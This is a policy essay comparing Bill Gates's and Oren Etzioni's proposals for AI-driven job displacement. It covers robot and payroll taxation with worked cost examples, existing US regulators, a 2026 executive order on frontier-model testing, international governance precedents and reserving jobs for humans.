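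A company can pay 21% tax on its profits and still face a rate near zero on a new machine. Suppose the $60,000 robot works for one year, brings in $63,600 and is then worthless, a return of 6%. The write-off saves the company $12,600 when it buys the robot. A year later the company owes 21% of $63,600, or $13,356. At 6% interest, that payment is worth $12,600 at the time of purchase, so the government has collected nothing overall. The government gains only if the robot earns more than an ordinary return, and then it collects 21% of the extra. If the company borrows to buy the robot, it can usually deduct the interest as well, up to a limit that the 2025 law also changed (Cilluffo, Buffie and colleagues, *Tax Provisions in P.L. 119-21, the FY2025 Reconciliation Law*, 2025). The tax on the investment can then be negative.

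This weakens an objection that Friedman made to Gates's 2017 idea in *A Proposal to Triple Tax Robots*. He pointed out that when a corporation owns a robot, the government taxes the income it earns as profit and then taxes shareholders on their dividends, so a robot tax would be a third tax on the same money. That is right about a very profitable robot, but on an ordinary one the immediate write-off cancels the corporate tax, and many shareholders hold their shares in accounts that owe no tax on dividends.

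Acemoglu and colleagues concluded that the tax system encourages companies to automate more than is good for society. In their model, the best combination of taxes would raise employment by about 4%. That combination taxes capital more heavily than labor, so it goes further than Etzioni's equal treatment. With those taxes in place, there would be no reason to tax automation separately. A tax on automation would help only if Congress can't or won't adopt them, and it would then raise employment by between 1% and 2%.

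The Tax Foundation would see nothing to correct in the same 5%. It regards a tax on ordinary returns as a penalty for investing instead of spending, so it thinks the write-off removes a distortion. Economists have disagreed for decades about how investment responds to tax. If companies invest much less when the tax rises, workers have fewer machines to work with and earn less. Acemoglu and colleagues think the response is modest enough for capital to bear more of the tax burden.

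### Three ways to equalize the taxes

Etzioni doesn't say how Congress should equalize taxes on labor and capital. Ramzanali lists 34 ways to tax AI. Ten of the taxes would fall on data centers, two on chips, three on data, and ten on AI companies and their products. Five are general reforms, such as a value-added tax. The other four are automation taxes on employers: a robot tax, equal taxation of labor and capital, a layoff tax, and a surcharge for displaced workers. Ramzanali treats the robot tax and equal taxation as separate policies, whereas Etzioni moves from one to the other as though they were the same. Irwin and colleagues are closer to Etzioni because they define a robot tax as a way to restore neutrality between human and automated labor.

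The table applies three possible changes to the $60,000 example.

| Change | Effect on cost after tax | Who gains | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abolish the employer's payroll tax | Worker falls from $51,026 to $47,400 | Employers at first, and workers later if pay rises | Social Security and Medicare, or the taxpayers who replace the money |
| Return to slower write-offs | Robot rises from $47,400 to $48,612 | The Treasury, mostly in the early years | Every company that buys equipment, whether or not it replaces anyone |
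| Charge a 7.65% levy on robots | Robot rises from $47,400 to $51,026 | The Treasury, and workers whom robots only slightly undercut | Companies that use robots, and their customers |

Abolishing the employer's payroll tax would fit the principle best, but it would cost nearly half of the $1.8 trillion that payroll taxes raise each year. It might also increase employment less than the table suggests. Many economists think employers pass most of their share of the tax on to workers over time by paying them less. If so, abolishing it would eventually raise wages and leave the cost of employing someone about the same.

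Slower write-offs would raise money, though far too little to pay for that. Parks puts the ten-year cost of making the immediate write-off for equipment permanent at $473 billion, or about $47 billion a year. Using that money to cut payroll tax would lower the combined rate from 15.3% to about 14.9%, saving the employer and the worker on $60,000 around $240 a year between them. Slower write-offs alone also wouldn't make the robot cost as much as the worker. To do that, Congress would have to refuse any deduction for about 29% of the robot's price.

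They would also affect a farmer buying a tractor and a hospital company buying a scanner. Parks says that several studies found immediate write-offs increased investment and employment, with mixed effects on pay, and that one found particular benefits for young workers and people with less education. The Tax Foundation has a position to defend, and evidence about earlier equipment may not apply to machines that can do most of a job. Still, the evidence weighs against removing the write-off as a way to help young workers.

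A levy on robots is the most direct way to close the gap, but someone has to decide what to tax. Irwin and colleagues rate an automation levy as hard to audit and payroll tax reform as easy. South Korea's policy, often called the world's first robot tax, avoided the problem by reducing an existing tax credit for companies that invested in automation instead of taxing robots. Faivre and Cen cite research suggesting that the policy could be a cost-effective way to create jobs. The United States has no equivalent credit that applies only to automation.

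A layoff tax would be easier to define, but it would not cover young people whom companies never hired. It could make that problem worse, since an employer who expects to pay for dismissing someone has another reason not to take on a trainee.

Raising the corporate tax rate wouldn't reduce the incentive Etzioni complains of, because it wouldn't change the relative cost of the worker and the robot. At 28% instead of 21%, the worker would cost $46,505 after tax and the robot $43,200, so the worker would still be 7.65% more expensive. The higher rate could pay for retraining, which is one of Etzioni's aims.

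Etzioni thinks Congress could equalize taxes "next session". Gates is less hopeful about his own changes, and told Axios that politics is more polarized than he has ever seen. Which of them is right depends on how Congress would equalize taxes. It could slow write-offs by amending one section of the tax code, and Ramzanali cites a poll in which 69% of working-class voters supported taxing large corporations that replace workers with AI. A group that campaigns for such policies published the poll, so the real figure may be lower. But replacing half of payroll tax would be as hard as Gates says.

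### Whether economic theory supports taxing robots

The traditional argument against a robot tax comes from Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, who proved in 1971 that a government with enough other taxes should not tax the things companies use in production. Such a tax reduces what economists call production efficiency, meaning the economy produces less from the same resources. If a robot can do $60,000 worth of work for $40,000, a tax that stops the company from buying it wastes $20,000. The government would do better to allow the purchase, tax the people who gain from it, and compensate the displaced worker.

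The result holds only if the government can tax different kinds of workers differently. In practice it sees how much people earn but can't easily tell whose job a robot could do. A robot tax helps these workers without the government having to identify them, because it keeps up demand for their labor and so their wages fall less. The government can then redistribute less through income tax, which discourages work. But a robot tax also reduces output, and this loss has to be weighed against the benefit.

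João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles, in *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), found that robots should be taxed, but only temporarily. In their model, people choose between routine work, which robots can do, and other work, and can't change later. The best policy is to tax robots until the workers who have already chosen routine work retire, and then to end the tax. Later generations know about the robots when they choose, so a tax would only encourage them to train for jobs that robots do more cheaply.

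This fits Gates's 55-year-old construction worker very well, but it fits the Stanford evidence less well because the workers losing ground in that study are 22 to 25. A recent computer science graduate has already made part of the choice but has 40 years to change it. The model would support helping that graduate for a few years, but would give less support to a tax that drew younger students into the same field.

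Even where theory supports a robot tax, the best rate seems to be low. In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning used evidence on how industrial robots affected American wages to estimate the best tax at between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value. On the $60,000 robot that is $600 to $2,220, less than the payroll tax the employer avoids. They also showed that the best tax may fall as automation spreads and inequality grows. Uwe Thuemmel similarly found in *Optimal Taxation of Robots* (2023) that the tax and its benefits become negligible as robots get cheaper. Gates wants the tax because he expects robots to become much cheaper. But when robots are very cheap, a tax small enough to be worth its cost protects few jobs, and income tax and benefits can help displaced workers at less expense.

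Two papers from 2026 are more favorable to a tax. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) starts from the fact that displaced workers spend less. A company that replaces a worker saves the whole wage, while most of the lost spending hurts other companies, so each company automates more than is good for all of them together. Suppose a company chooses its level of automation a to maximize its profit π(a). Under a tax on profits at rate t, it maximizes (1 − t)π(a), which is highest at the same a, so the tax does not change how much it automates. If the company is instead charged τ for each automated task, it maximizes π(a) − τa, and the most profitable level of automation falls.

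The algebra also explains why a higher corporate tax rate had no effect in the $60,000 example. The argument for the charge is less certain, because it depends on the lost spending not being replaced. Shareholders who receive the extra profit may spend some of it, customers may spend what they save from lower prices, and the Federal Reserve can cut interest rates when demand is weak.

*Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) extends an earlier model of capital taxation to AI, and finds that taxing AI becomes optimal when people in cognitive jobs start to consider switching to manual ones. It suggests this could happen soon. The Stanford payroll records are consistent with such a switch but don't prove it. Because the finding is about AI in general, it supports Gates's proposal to tax tokens and robots more than Etzioni's proposal to tax only robots.

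### Bessen, the Tax Foundation and a little inefficiency

James Bessen, an economist at Boston University's law school, replied to Gates in Fortune (2017) that a robot tax would slow job growth because automation was increasing employment in most industries. His best-known example is the cash machine, which cut the number of tellers in an average urban branch from 20 to 13. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the total number of tellers grew. He also found that jobs for paralegals and other legal assistants grew 1.1% a year from 2000 to 2013, even as software took over much of the document searching.

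Bessen thinks automation's effect on jobs depends on demand. Between 1810 and 1910, machines took over 98% of the labor needed to make a yard of cloth, but cloth consumption per person rose tenfold and the number of textile workers grew. By the 1950s people had all the cotton they wanted, and further automation reduced employment. The earlier rise in consumption per person could not have prevented job losses by itself. With one-fiftieth of the labor in each yard and ten times as many yards per person, textile employment would have fallen by 80% relative to the population. The American population also grew nearly thirteenfold over that century, and population growth won't offset AI's effect on jobs in the same way.

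The teller example is also weaker now, because customers have moved to online banking and banks employ far fewer tellers than they did in 2017. But Bessen's general point still holds. A robot tax would fall on machines that create jobs as well as those that destroy them, and nobody can reliably tell in advance which machines will do which. Robert Seamans of New York University made a related objection in 2017, which Pringle quotes. He argued that taxing robots that complement workers would reduce hiring and slow wage growth.

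Bunn and Muresiano (2026), both of the Tax Foundation, object on principle to a special tax on AI in *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong*, written in June, before Gates's essay. They argue that good tax policy has simple rules, low rates and broad bases, and avoids penalizing investment, whatever the latest technology is. They point out that the United States once relied on tariffs and taxes on particular goods because these were easy to collect, and that better technology later made it possible to tax income broadly. In their view, a special tax on AI would reverse that progress. They also doubt that there is an emergency, since workers' share of national income has been roughly stable and employers made about 63 million hires in 2025.

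They mention taxes on tokens and computing power rather than robots, but a robot tax would violate the same principles. Those principles give less reason to reject Etzioni's version, a payroll tax cut, which would single out no technology and penalize no investment. They are skeptical of proposals to tax labor more lightly than capital, but a cut that only removed labor's present disadvantage would not do that. The main obstacle is paying for the cut, particularly since they also worry about the deficit.

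Gates replies to such critics that the country can afford "a little inefficiency". How much inefficiency the tax would cause depends on whether it goes beyond taxing robots and workers equally. Suppose the $60,000 wage reflects what the worker could produce in another job. At present an employer will pay up to $64,590 for a robot to avoid the payroll tax, wasting as much as $4,590. A levy of that amount removes the waste, so up to this point the robot tax makes the economy more efficient. If Congress doubled the levy, employers would keep the worker unless the robot cost less than about $55,400. This would preserve some jobs at an extra cost of up to $4,590 a year each. That could be worthwhile if the worker would otherwise be unemployed, because the country would then lose less by having a person do the job.

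But a tax this small protects only workers who cost about as much as the machine. Gates worries about the worker earning $20 an hour "who loses their job to a $10-an-hour robot". With payroll tax, that worker costs the employer $21.53 an hour. Taxing the robot at the same rate would add 77 cents an hour to its cost. To save the job, the tax would have to exceed $11.53 an hour, or 115% of the robot's cost, which would cause far more than a little inefficiency. At the levels anyone has seriously proposed, the tax might raise some money and delay some replacements where the costs are close, but it would not stop the kind Gates describes.

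### What counts as a robot

Congress would also have to define a robot. The International Organization for Standardization defines one, roughly, as a programmed machine that moves and acts with some autonomy. That covers a welding arm and probably a warehouse cart. It is less clear whether it covers a combine harvester that steers itself, and it leaves out a self-checkout till, which replaces a cashier but doesn't move. If the levy depended on autonomy, manufacturers could avoid it by keeping a person nominally in control. If it depended on whether the machine had replaced somebody, a company that opened a new warehouse with robots would pay nothing, while an older competitor that installed the same robots to replace workers would pay.

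Most importantly for this dispute, the definition leaves out AI software. Young software developers and customer service workers compete with such software, so a tax on physical robots would not help them, at least until robots can do the jobs they move into.

Etzioni's reasoning also applies to software. If an employer pays $60,000 for an AI service instead of a worker, it deducts the fee and owes no payroll tax on it, so the service costs $47,400 after tax, the same as the robot. If avoiding payroll tax justifies taxing the robot, it also justifies taxing the service. At the same 7.65%, the tax on the $20,000 AI service from the earlier example would be $1,530 a year, two and a half times what Casar's token tax would collect. Etzioni could charge employers and give the tax another name, but it would still be a percentage tax on the use of AI, and most of his objections to the token tax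 would apply to it.

He could reply that buying a robot is a better sign of a lost job than buying tokens. That may be true of a robot designed to do one person's work, but his column makes a different argument, which depends only on how the government taxes each purchase. Bessen's example of cash machines also shows that employment in a job can grow even as a machine does part of the work.

Slower write-offs would affect AI software indirectly, because AI companies and their suppliers write off the servers that run it. Ramzanali reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, partly from write-offs, and that Microsoft's effective tax rate was 2.4%. But returning to the ordinary schedule would add only about 2% to the cost of a server. It would add less than that to the price of the AI service, which also has to cover research,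 staff and electricity, so it would hardly affect an employer's choice between the service and a worker.

Cutting payroll tax is the only one of these changes that treats the robot, the AI service and the self-checkout till alike, and Congress wouldn't have to define any of them. It best fits Etzioni's principle and is consistent with his rejection of the token tax. But his plans for retraining and wage top-ups rely on "the proceeds" of equal taxation, and a payroll tax cut would raise no money. He would have to find money to replace what Social Security and Medicare lost, plus more for the displaced workers.

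## New institutions or existing regulators

Etzioni's proposed tax changes would need an act of Congress, but he thinks regulators can deal with many of AI's other harms now under existing laws. Gates gives priority to new institutions. Regulators have most of the powers Etzioni describes, though the government narrowed several of them in 2025 and 2026. None of these powers covers job displacement, the problem both men start from.

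### The two positions

Gates argues that AI affects too many things at once for any existing agency to handle. In *AI and the crucial decisions that lie ahead, according to Bill Gates*, Gates (2026) lists public health, the financial system, policing and transport, as well as jobs, security and elections. He therefore wants national bodies to coordinate the departments involved. He also wants an international organization, because even a country that organizes itself well "will still be exposed to risks that cross borders" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bill Gates calls for creation of global body*). He accepts that the United States and China would have to cooperate to some degree.

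Gates's first step is more modest. In *High tech leader demands restraints on AI*, an abridged version of the essay, he asks national leaders to bring economists, technologists, business leaders and workers together regularly to find out where existing institutions are failing and what new powers they may need. Like Etzioni, he would start with the agencies a country already has.

Etzioni replies that new institutions take years and that the United Nations is "the cautionary tale" for international bureaucracy. In his interview with Hutchinson, he said the United States doesn't need new agencies, "to the extent possible", and that existing ones should adopt the right policies. In his GeekWire column, he writes that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, can rule on AI in diagnosis, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can pursue AI-enabled fraud, and a banking regulator can remind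 lenders that "a bank can't deny your mortgage because a model felt like it".

### The FDA and AI in diagnosis

Etzioni's best example is the FDA. Federal law gives it authority over medical devices, and software counts as a device, with some exceptions, if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) reports that the agency has authorized about 1,450 AI devices, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology. Most went through 510(k) review, in which the manufacturer of a moderate-risk device shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

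The agency defended that review this year. The company Harrison.ai had petitioned it to exempt four types of radiology software under certain conditions, and to let manufacturers judge for themselves what each product's risks required. The FDA refused on April 1, as Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. It said that clearance for one product doesn't show that a company can build the next one properly. Over several years, the FDA had put every device it eventually cleared in one category on hold first, each time partly because of problems with performance tests or results. Many of those manufacturers had won authorization before. Harrison.ai also argued that radiologists would notice the software's mistakes. The FDA answered that a doctor reading a screening mammogram often can't tell a correct warning from a false one without a biopsy.

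The FDA has been giving up oversight in other areas. In January it revised two guidance documents, without asking for public comment, to limit which wellness products and clinical decision software it regulates (Al-Faruque, 2026, *FDA relaxes oversight of general wellness devices, CDS software*). The American College of Radiology notes that the FDA still regulates software that analyzes medical images to recommend a diagnosis. The FDA also announced a pilot program in December 2025 that lets participating manufacturers offer digital health devices without premarket authorization, according to the law firm Duane Morris.

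Etzioni's example is weakest for generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. The Congressional Research Service found that by June 2026 the FDA did not appear to have authorized any device that uses it. On August 18, eight days before Gates's essay, the agency published a discussion paper asking how it should assess such devices before and after they go on sale (FDA (2026)). It received hundreds of comments, but in November it was still only planning a policy, Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*. Part of the difficulty is that the FDA traditionally reviews a device at one point in time and expects it to stay much the same, though since 2022 Congress has let manufacturers get some future changes approved in advance. The FDA's authority also depends on what the maker intends the product to be used for, so a company that sells a general chatbot can say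 the chatbot isn't a medical product, even if millions of people describe their symptoms to it.

### The FTC and AI-enabled fraud

The FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices whatever technology a company uses, so the FTC didn't need a new law to bring AI cases. Most of those cases have concerned false claims about AI. In August 2025, for example, the FTC sued Air AI, which advertised its software as a replacement for human customer service staff, alleging that the company made deceptive promises about earnings and refunds. If the software had worked as advertised and Air AI had kept its promises, the FTC would have had no case, even if customer service workers had lost their jobs.

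Fraud committed with AI is harder for existing regulators to pursue. An FTC rule that took effect in 2024 bans impersonating a business or a government agency, and lets the commission ask a court for refunds and fines. The rule matters because a 2021 Supreme Court decision took away the FTC's main way of getting refunds in ordinary deception cases. But the rule did not cover a criminal who clones a grandson's voice and asks his grandmother for bail money. That same year, the commission proposed extending it to impersonation of individuals.

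Congress has since expanded the FTC's powers in one area. The Take It Down Act of 2025 requires online platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC has been able to enforce this requirement since May 2026.

The FTC has become more reluctant to hold toolmakers responsible. In 2024 it accused Rytr of selling a writing tool that customers could use to produce fake reviews, and Rytr accepted an order to stop offering the service. The FTC canceled the order in December 2025, saying that its complaint had not shown a violation and that the order burdened AI innovation. A reasonable argument for canceling it is that almost any writing tool can produce a fake review. But the toolmaker is often the only party the FTC can find, because the scammers may be abroad and anonymous.

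The FTC also can't send anyone to prison. In June 2026 President Trump told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. A phone scam that uses a cloned voice is still a crime, but it falls outside that priority if it involves no hacking.

### Bank regulators and mortgage refusals

Etzioni is right that nobody needs a new agency to police mortgage refusals, but the law is narrower than he suggests. A lender may refuse a mortgage because of a model's score, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 requires it to give the rejected applicant specific reasons, or say that the applicant can ask for them. The Act also bans discrimination by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. A lender breaks the law if the only reason it gives is that the model scored the applicant too low. It must give the actual main reasons for the score, such as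 debts that are too high for the applicant's income.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the rules under the act, has already taken the position Etzioni wants from a regulator. In 2022 it told lenders that they must give reasons even if their model is complex. In 2023 it added that they can't pick the nearest reason from a standard form if it isn't the true one.

Regulators have been retreating on discrimination. A model can treat a group worse without anyone intending it, for instance by relying on a factor that is more common in that group. Regulators have traditionally dealt with this through disparate impact, the principle that a practice can be illegal because of its unjustified effects, without proof of intent. In April 2025 Trump told agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national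 banks, dropped disparate impact from its examinations in July. In November the CFPB proposed removing it from the rules under the 1974 act. Intent is especially hard to prove when a model makes the decision, so these changes weaken the law in the cases that worry Etzioni.

States can fill some of the gap. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by the Massachusetts attorney general about its lending models. One was that a model had disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants by using the average loan default rate at each applicant's college.

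### Why none of this protects a job

Etzioni's three examples are about protecting a patient, a fraud victim and a borrower. If a bank replaced its loan officers with a model that was accurate, gave proper reasons and didn't discriminate, the bank would satisfy every regulator, but the loan officers would still be out of work.

Good regulation could even speed up displacement, since Gates expects the largest losses once AI is reliable enough to work unchecked. A hospital would want evidence of reliability before it cut the number of people reading scans, and FDA clearance provides some. But certain software that advises health professionals is exempt from FDA review if they can check the basis for its advice themselves, which gives developers a small reason to keep a professional involved. The law also exempts software for hospital administration, so the FDA does not regulate the software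 a hospital uses to automate its billing office.

The Labor Department has little power here either. Federal law generally requires employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. The department can't stop the layoff, and workers who get no notice have to sue. A company that stops hiring trainees doesn't have to tell anybody.

A new agency would not fix this by itself. A national body that could only set priorities would have no money for retraining and no authority over hiring. Casar's token tax bill would create a jobs agency with its own revenue, but Congress could give the same role and revenue to the existing Labor Department. Gates's argument about coordination is more persuasive. Without coordination, the Labor Department could pay to retrain call center workers as medical billing clerks while health officials encouraged hospitals to automate billing.

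### The June executive order and dangerous models

Gates also worries about what the most capable models could help people do. In Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026), he describes the risks in cybersecurity, biology, human relationships and control of AI as "all like flashing either yellow or red". Etzioni's column doesn't discuss most of these risks, and none of the three kinds of regulator he names has general authority over them.

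The federal government's main response is an executive order that Trump signed on June 2, 2026. According to the text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the process has three steps:

1. Officials develop classified tests of how capable AI models are at cyber operations, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models".
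2. A developer may volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can use the model to strengthen their defenses early.

The order does not authorize any licensing or approval requirement.

Gates asked GeekWire what threshold the government was examining and what it would do when a model crossed it. "The whole thing seems so empty to me", he said. The order provides for a threshold, but the threshold is classified, and a developer could still release a model that crossed it because the order gives the government no way to delay a release. "Empty" is still a little harsh, because early access could let defenders fix weaknesses before attackers find them. The order also leaves out the danger Gates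 gave as an example, a model that can design new molecules and so help someone engineer a disease. The Commerce Department's AI testing center evaluates models for biological and chemical risks, but under voluntary agreements with developers (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

On August 3 the White House said the framework was complete but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day technology companies were in Washington reviewing what Forlini (2026) called the current draft. Keeping the tests secret is reasonable, since a developer could otherwise train a model to score well or badly on them. There is less apparent reason to keep the public from knowing what happens after a model fails one.

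Ten days after signing the order, the administration used a much stronger existing power. The Commerce Department told Anthropic to get an export license before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic shut off both models for everyone that night (Fortune (2026)), presumably because it couldn't sort its customers by nationality in a few hours. The department withdrew the directive on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation.

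This supports Etzioni better than any of his own examples, because an existing agency stopped the release of a frontier model within hours. But export controls are a poor substitute for safety rules. They depend on who is using a model, so an American criminal could have kept his access under the directive, and they generally don't apply to software anyone can download freely. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government never published the directive, so other developers could not learn from it what they had to avoid.

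Gates wants mandatory monitoring of any model that can design molecules, including free ones, and rules to stop companies from copying a model elsewhere and removing the monitoring. This would probably take an act of Congress. Open-weight models would also make the rules hard to enforce, as they would a token tax. The government could punish someone for removing the monitoring from a downloaded model, but it may never find out.

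### How long new institutions take

Gates's three international models took less time to set up than Etzioni's remark about the UN might suggest, but they took much longer to become effective.

| Arrangement | Starting point | Agreement | In force | Later development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear inspections | President Eisenhower proposes an agency, December 1953 | October 1956 | July 1957 | A 1970 treaty requires inspections in member states without nuclear weapons |
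| Aviation rules | Conference opens in Chicago, November 1944 | December 1944 | April 1947 | Regular audits of countries' safety oversight begin in 1999 |
| Ozone protection | Scientists report the ozone hole, May 1985 | September 1987 | January 1989 | Countries tighten the limits from 1990 |

Each took between about two and a half and four years to go from its starting point to entry into force. If work on an AI organization had begun when Gates published his essay, it would be running in early 2029 on the aviation timetable and in spring 2030 on the other two. Etzioni thinks it may already be too late to act by August 2029. These dates are also optimistic, because chemists had warned about the ozone layer in 1974 and countries had agreed on an earlier aviation convention in 1919. Microsoft's *Global governance* (2024) describes how the nuclear agency has taken on more work since it was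 founded, such as setting safety standards and giving countries technical help.

The ozone agreement is the most encouraging precedent. Governments signed it while scientists were still arguing about what had caused the hole, and they included a procedure for tightening the limits on substances already covered without sending the treaty back to every country for ratification (KO Insights). An AI agreement could use the same method to update the capabilities that trigger an inspection. But it would be much harder to enforce, because anyone with the files can copy an AI model, whereas a limited number of factories made the chemicals and inspectors can weigh uranium.

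Combining all three models in one organization may be the least realistic part of Gates's plan. In 2023 OpenAI's founders proposed an agency for superintelligence equivalent to the nuclear agency, and the UN secretary-general supported the idea. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), the search for a single body had faded within a year, partly because the problems and the parties involved were too varied. In August 2025 the UN set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular meeting of governments, less than a year after its members had agreed to pursue both. Neither can force a country or a company to do anything, which probably helped.

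National bodies can be quicker to set up. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security, which Gates cites as an example, 14 months after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and it opened about three months later. Congress's auditors then kept parts of the department's management on their list of high-risk government operations for more than 20 years. The department was also a response to an attack, whereas Gates wants governments to build institutions before a crisis. The ozone agreement comes closest to what he wants, but most of the progress on it came after scientists had found the ozone hole.

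The two positions differ mainly in timing. An FDA policy on medical chatbots would not delay an international agreement, and Etzioni wants somebody to work on the regulators that don't yet exist. They do conflict over whether the United States needs a new national body above its departments. The June order is some evidence for Etzioni, since it got the Treasury, the NSA, the Commerce Department and the government's cybersecurity agency to produce a joint framework in about 60 days without such a body. But the order could not give those agencies the power to block a dangerous model or help a displaced worker, which would require new laws even if Congress never created another agency.

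## Jobs reserved for people and the shortage of care workers

Existing regulators can't stop a company from replacing its staff with AI, but a new law could reserve certain jobs for people, as Gates suggests in his Human Reserved proposal. In his GeekWire column, Etzioni calls this "his best idea but his most privileged one". He supports it for deeply personal work but warns that a shortage of care workers would mean only rich families get human care. His figures are accurate, but they are better evidence of low pay in care jobs than of a lack of available workers.

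### What Gates would reserve

The usual reason for keeping a human involved is that AI makes mistakes, so a doctor, for example, checks the software's work. As Redmond Channel Partner's *Bill Gates' Take on Jobs and AI* notes, that reason disappears once AI becomes reliable, and Gates wants one that would still apply. His example is the day-and-night care his father received in the late stages of Alzheimer's disease, which he calls "irreplaceably human". The caregivers knew when his father was hungry, even when he couldn't tell them.

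His comparison with a nature reserve explains why a country might deliberately give up something useful, but it doesn't help much with writing the rule. A job is harder to mark off than a piece of land because it is a collection of tasks that changes from year to year. For example, a nurse still has a nurse's job when software watches the monitors, writes the notes and suggests the dose.

Gates doesn't seem to want a strict boundary around the work reserved for people. He told Axios that people are clearly better suited to childcare and jury service. Jury service isn't an occupation, so he is thinking of tasks as well as jobs. The rules would also differ between countries. In *L’era turbolenta dell’AI è arrivata. Le scelte che facciamo ora sono fondamentali*, an Italian translation of the essay, Gates (2026) says some countries might insist that people look after the elderly, but Japan, which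 has a shrinking workforce, might welcome robot caregivers.

Gates also suggests introducing AI into some occupations gradually, over years or decades, and keeping part of the work for people permanently. He gives no schedule, but a country might, for example, allow robots on a tenth of building sites in the first year and on another tenth each year after that. The 55-year-old construction worker Gates describes would be 65 by the time the protection ended.

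### How much work 40% would be

The 40% of jobs that Gates mentioned to Axios is an upper limit, not a target, and he found even that share harder to reach than he had expected.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) put total US employment at 170.3 million in 2025, so Gates's 40% would be about 68 million jobs. Private health care and social assistance has roughly 24 million jobs, or 14% of the total. If Congress reserved all of them for people, including billing clerks' and receptionists' jobs, that would cover only about a third of the 68 million. Teachers would add several million more. Much of the rest would probably have to come from protecting people who can't easily change careers, which is the part of the idea Etzioni rejects.

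Gates told GeekWire that he had considered shorter workdays, so it isn't clear whether his 40% is a share of today's work or a share of today's number of workers, with each working fewer hours. Suppose the reserved work came to 30% of the hours people work now. If everyone went from 40 hours a week to 30, that work would employ 40% as many people as have jobs today. The amount of work wouldn't change, and each person would earn a quarter less unless hourly pay rose.

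### Who decides, and how companies might cheat

Gates wants the public to settle who would choose the reserved jobs and by what criteria, how to stop companies from cheating, and what to do about trade. Some states have already started to settle such questions. In August 2025, Illinois banned companies from offering therapy by AI, though licensed therapists may still use it for tasks such as scheduling and notes. The legislature decided what to reserve, and the state department that already licensed therapists enforces the ban with fines of up to $10,000. But the law covers services that amount to therapy, and someone who tells a general chatbot about a divorce may get much the same conversation without any company having advertised it as treatment.

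Professions that already need a license are the easiest to reserve for people, because an inspector can ask who signed the form. But a signature doesn't show who did the work. If a rule about discussing incurable diseases with patients only required a person in the room, a hospital could comply by sending one doctor to forty patients a day to read out a script the AI had written. The patients would lose most of what Gates wants to protect.

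Foreign competition matters less for care than for other work, because bathing someone or changing a nappy has to be done in person. Most construction also has to happen on site. But Axios reports that Gates would also consider temporary protection for manufacturing workers near the end of their careers. If an American factory had to keep these workers while a foreign competitor used robots, the foreign parts would be cheaper, and the protected workers could lose their jobs anyway when the factory closed. To prevent that, the government would also need a tariff. Call centers have the same problem, but they sell a service, so there are no goods for customs officers to inspect at the border.

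### Gas station attendants

Etzioni objects that protecting workers who have nowhere else to go saves their jobs only "for a while" and raises the price of the service in the meantime. The bans on self-service gasoline that New Jersey passed in 1949 and Oregon in 1951, officially because of the fire risk, offer a close comparison. They kept attendants employed after drivers elsewhere in the country began pumping their own gas. The attendants were competing with drivers rather than robots, but the question of what it costs to keep them is the same.

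He is right about the price. Ronald Johnson and Charles Romeo estimated in 2000 that the bans added three to five cents to a gallon. In 2018 Oregon began letting stations in its less populated counties offer self-service, and Vitor Melo found that this lowered prices there by about 4.4 cents. The bans probably preserved jobs too. Emek Basker, Lucia Foster and Shawn Klimek found that self-service stations elsewhere employed about a quarter fewer attendants per pump than similar full-service ones.

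The extra cost looks fairly modest. At 4.4 cents a gallon, a station selling 1.2 million gallons a year would collect $52,800 more from its customers, enough to employ one full-time and one part-time attendant at $17 an hour. Drivers also got to stay in their cars. But labor is a small part of the price of gasoline. In the earlier example, the $60,000 worker costs the employer $64,590 a year including payroll tax, while the AI service costs $20,000. Reserving that job for a person would more than triple the cost of the work.

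The gasoline bans have lasted much longer than Etzioni's "for a while." Oregon didn't allow self-service across the state until 2023, and then at no more than half of a station's pumps in the larger counties. New Jersey has kept its ban, and polls have found that most residents like it. This is a problem for Gates, who wants some protection to be temporary. After seventy years, the attendants whose jobs the states first protected had all been replaced, and the rules had gained new supporters. By then Oregon station owners were also complaining that they couldn't find enough attendants and had to close pumps. Etzioni worries about the same kind of shortage in care, where it would be much more serious.

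A higher price isn't necessarily a waste, however. If Congress reserves the $60,000 job, the employer spends $44,590 more than it would on AI, but that money goes toward the worker's pay. Whether the country as a whole is worse off depends on what the worker would otherwise do:

- If the worker would otherwise produce nothing, the country loses no work by keeping the job. It also saves the $20,000 of chips, electricity and staff time that the AI service would have used, assuming its price reflects its cost.
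- If the worker could do another job worth $45,000 to an employer, the country gives up $45,000 of work to save $20,000. It is $25,000 a year worse off.

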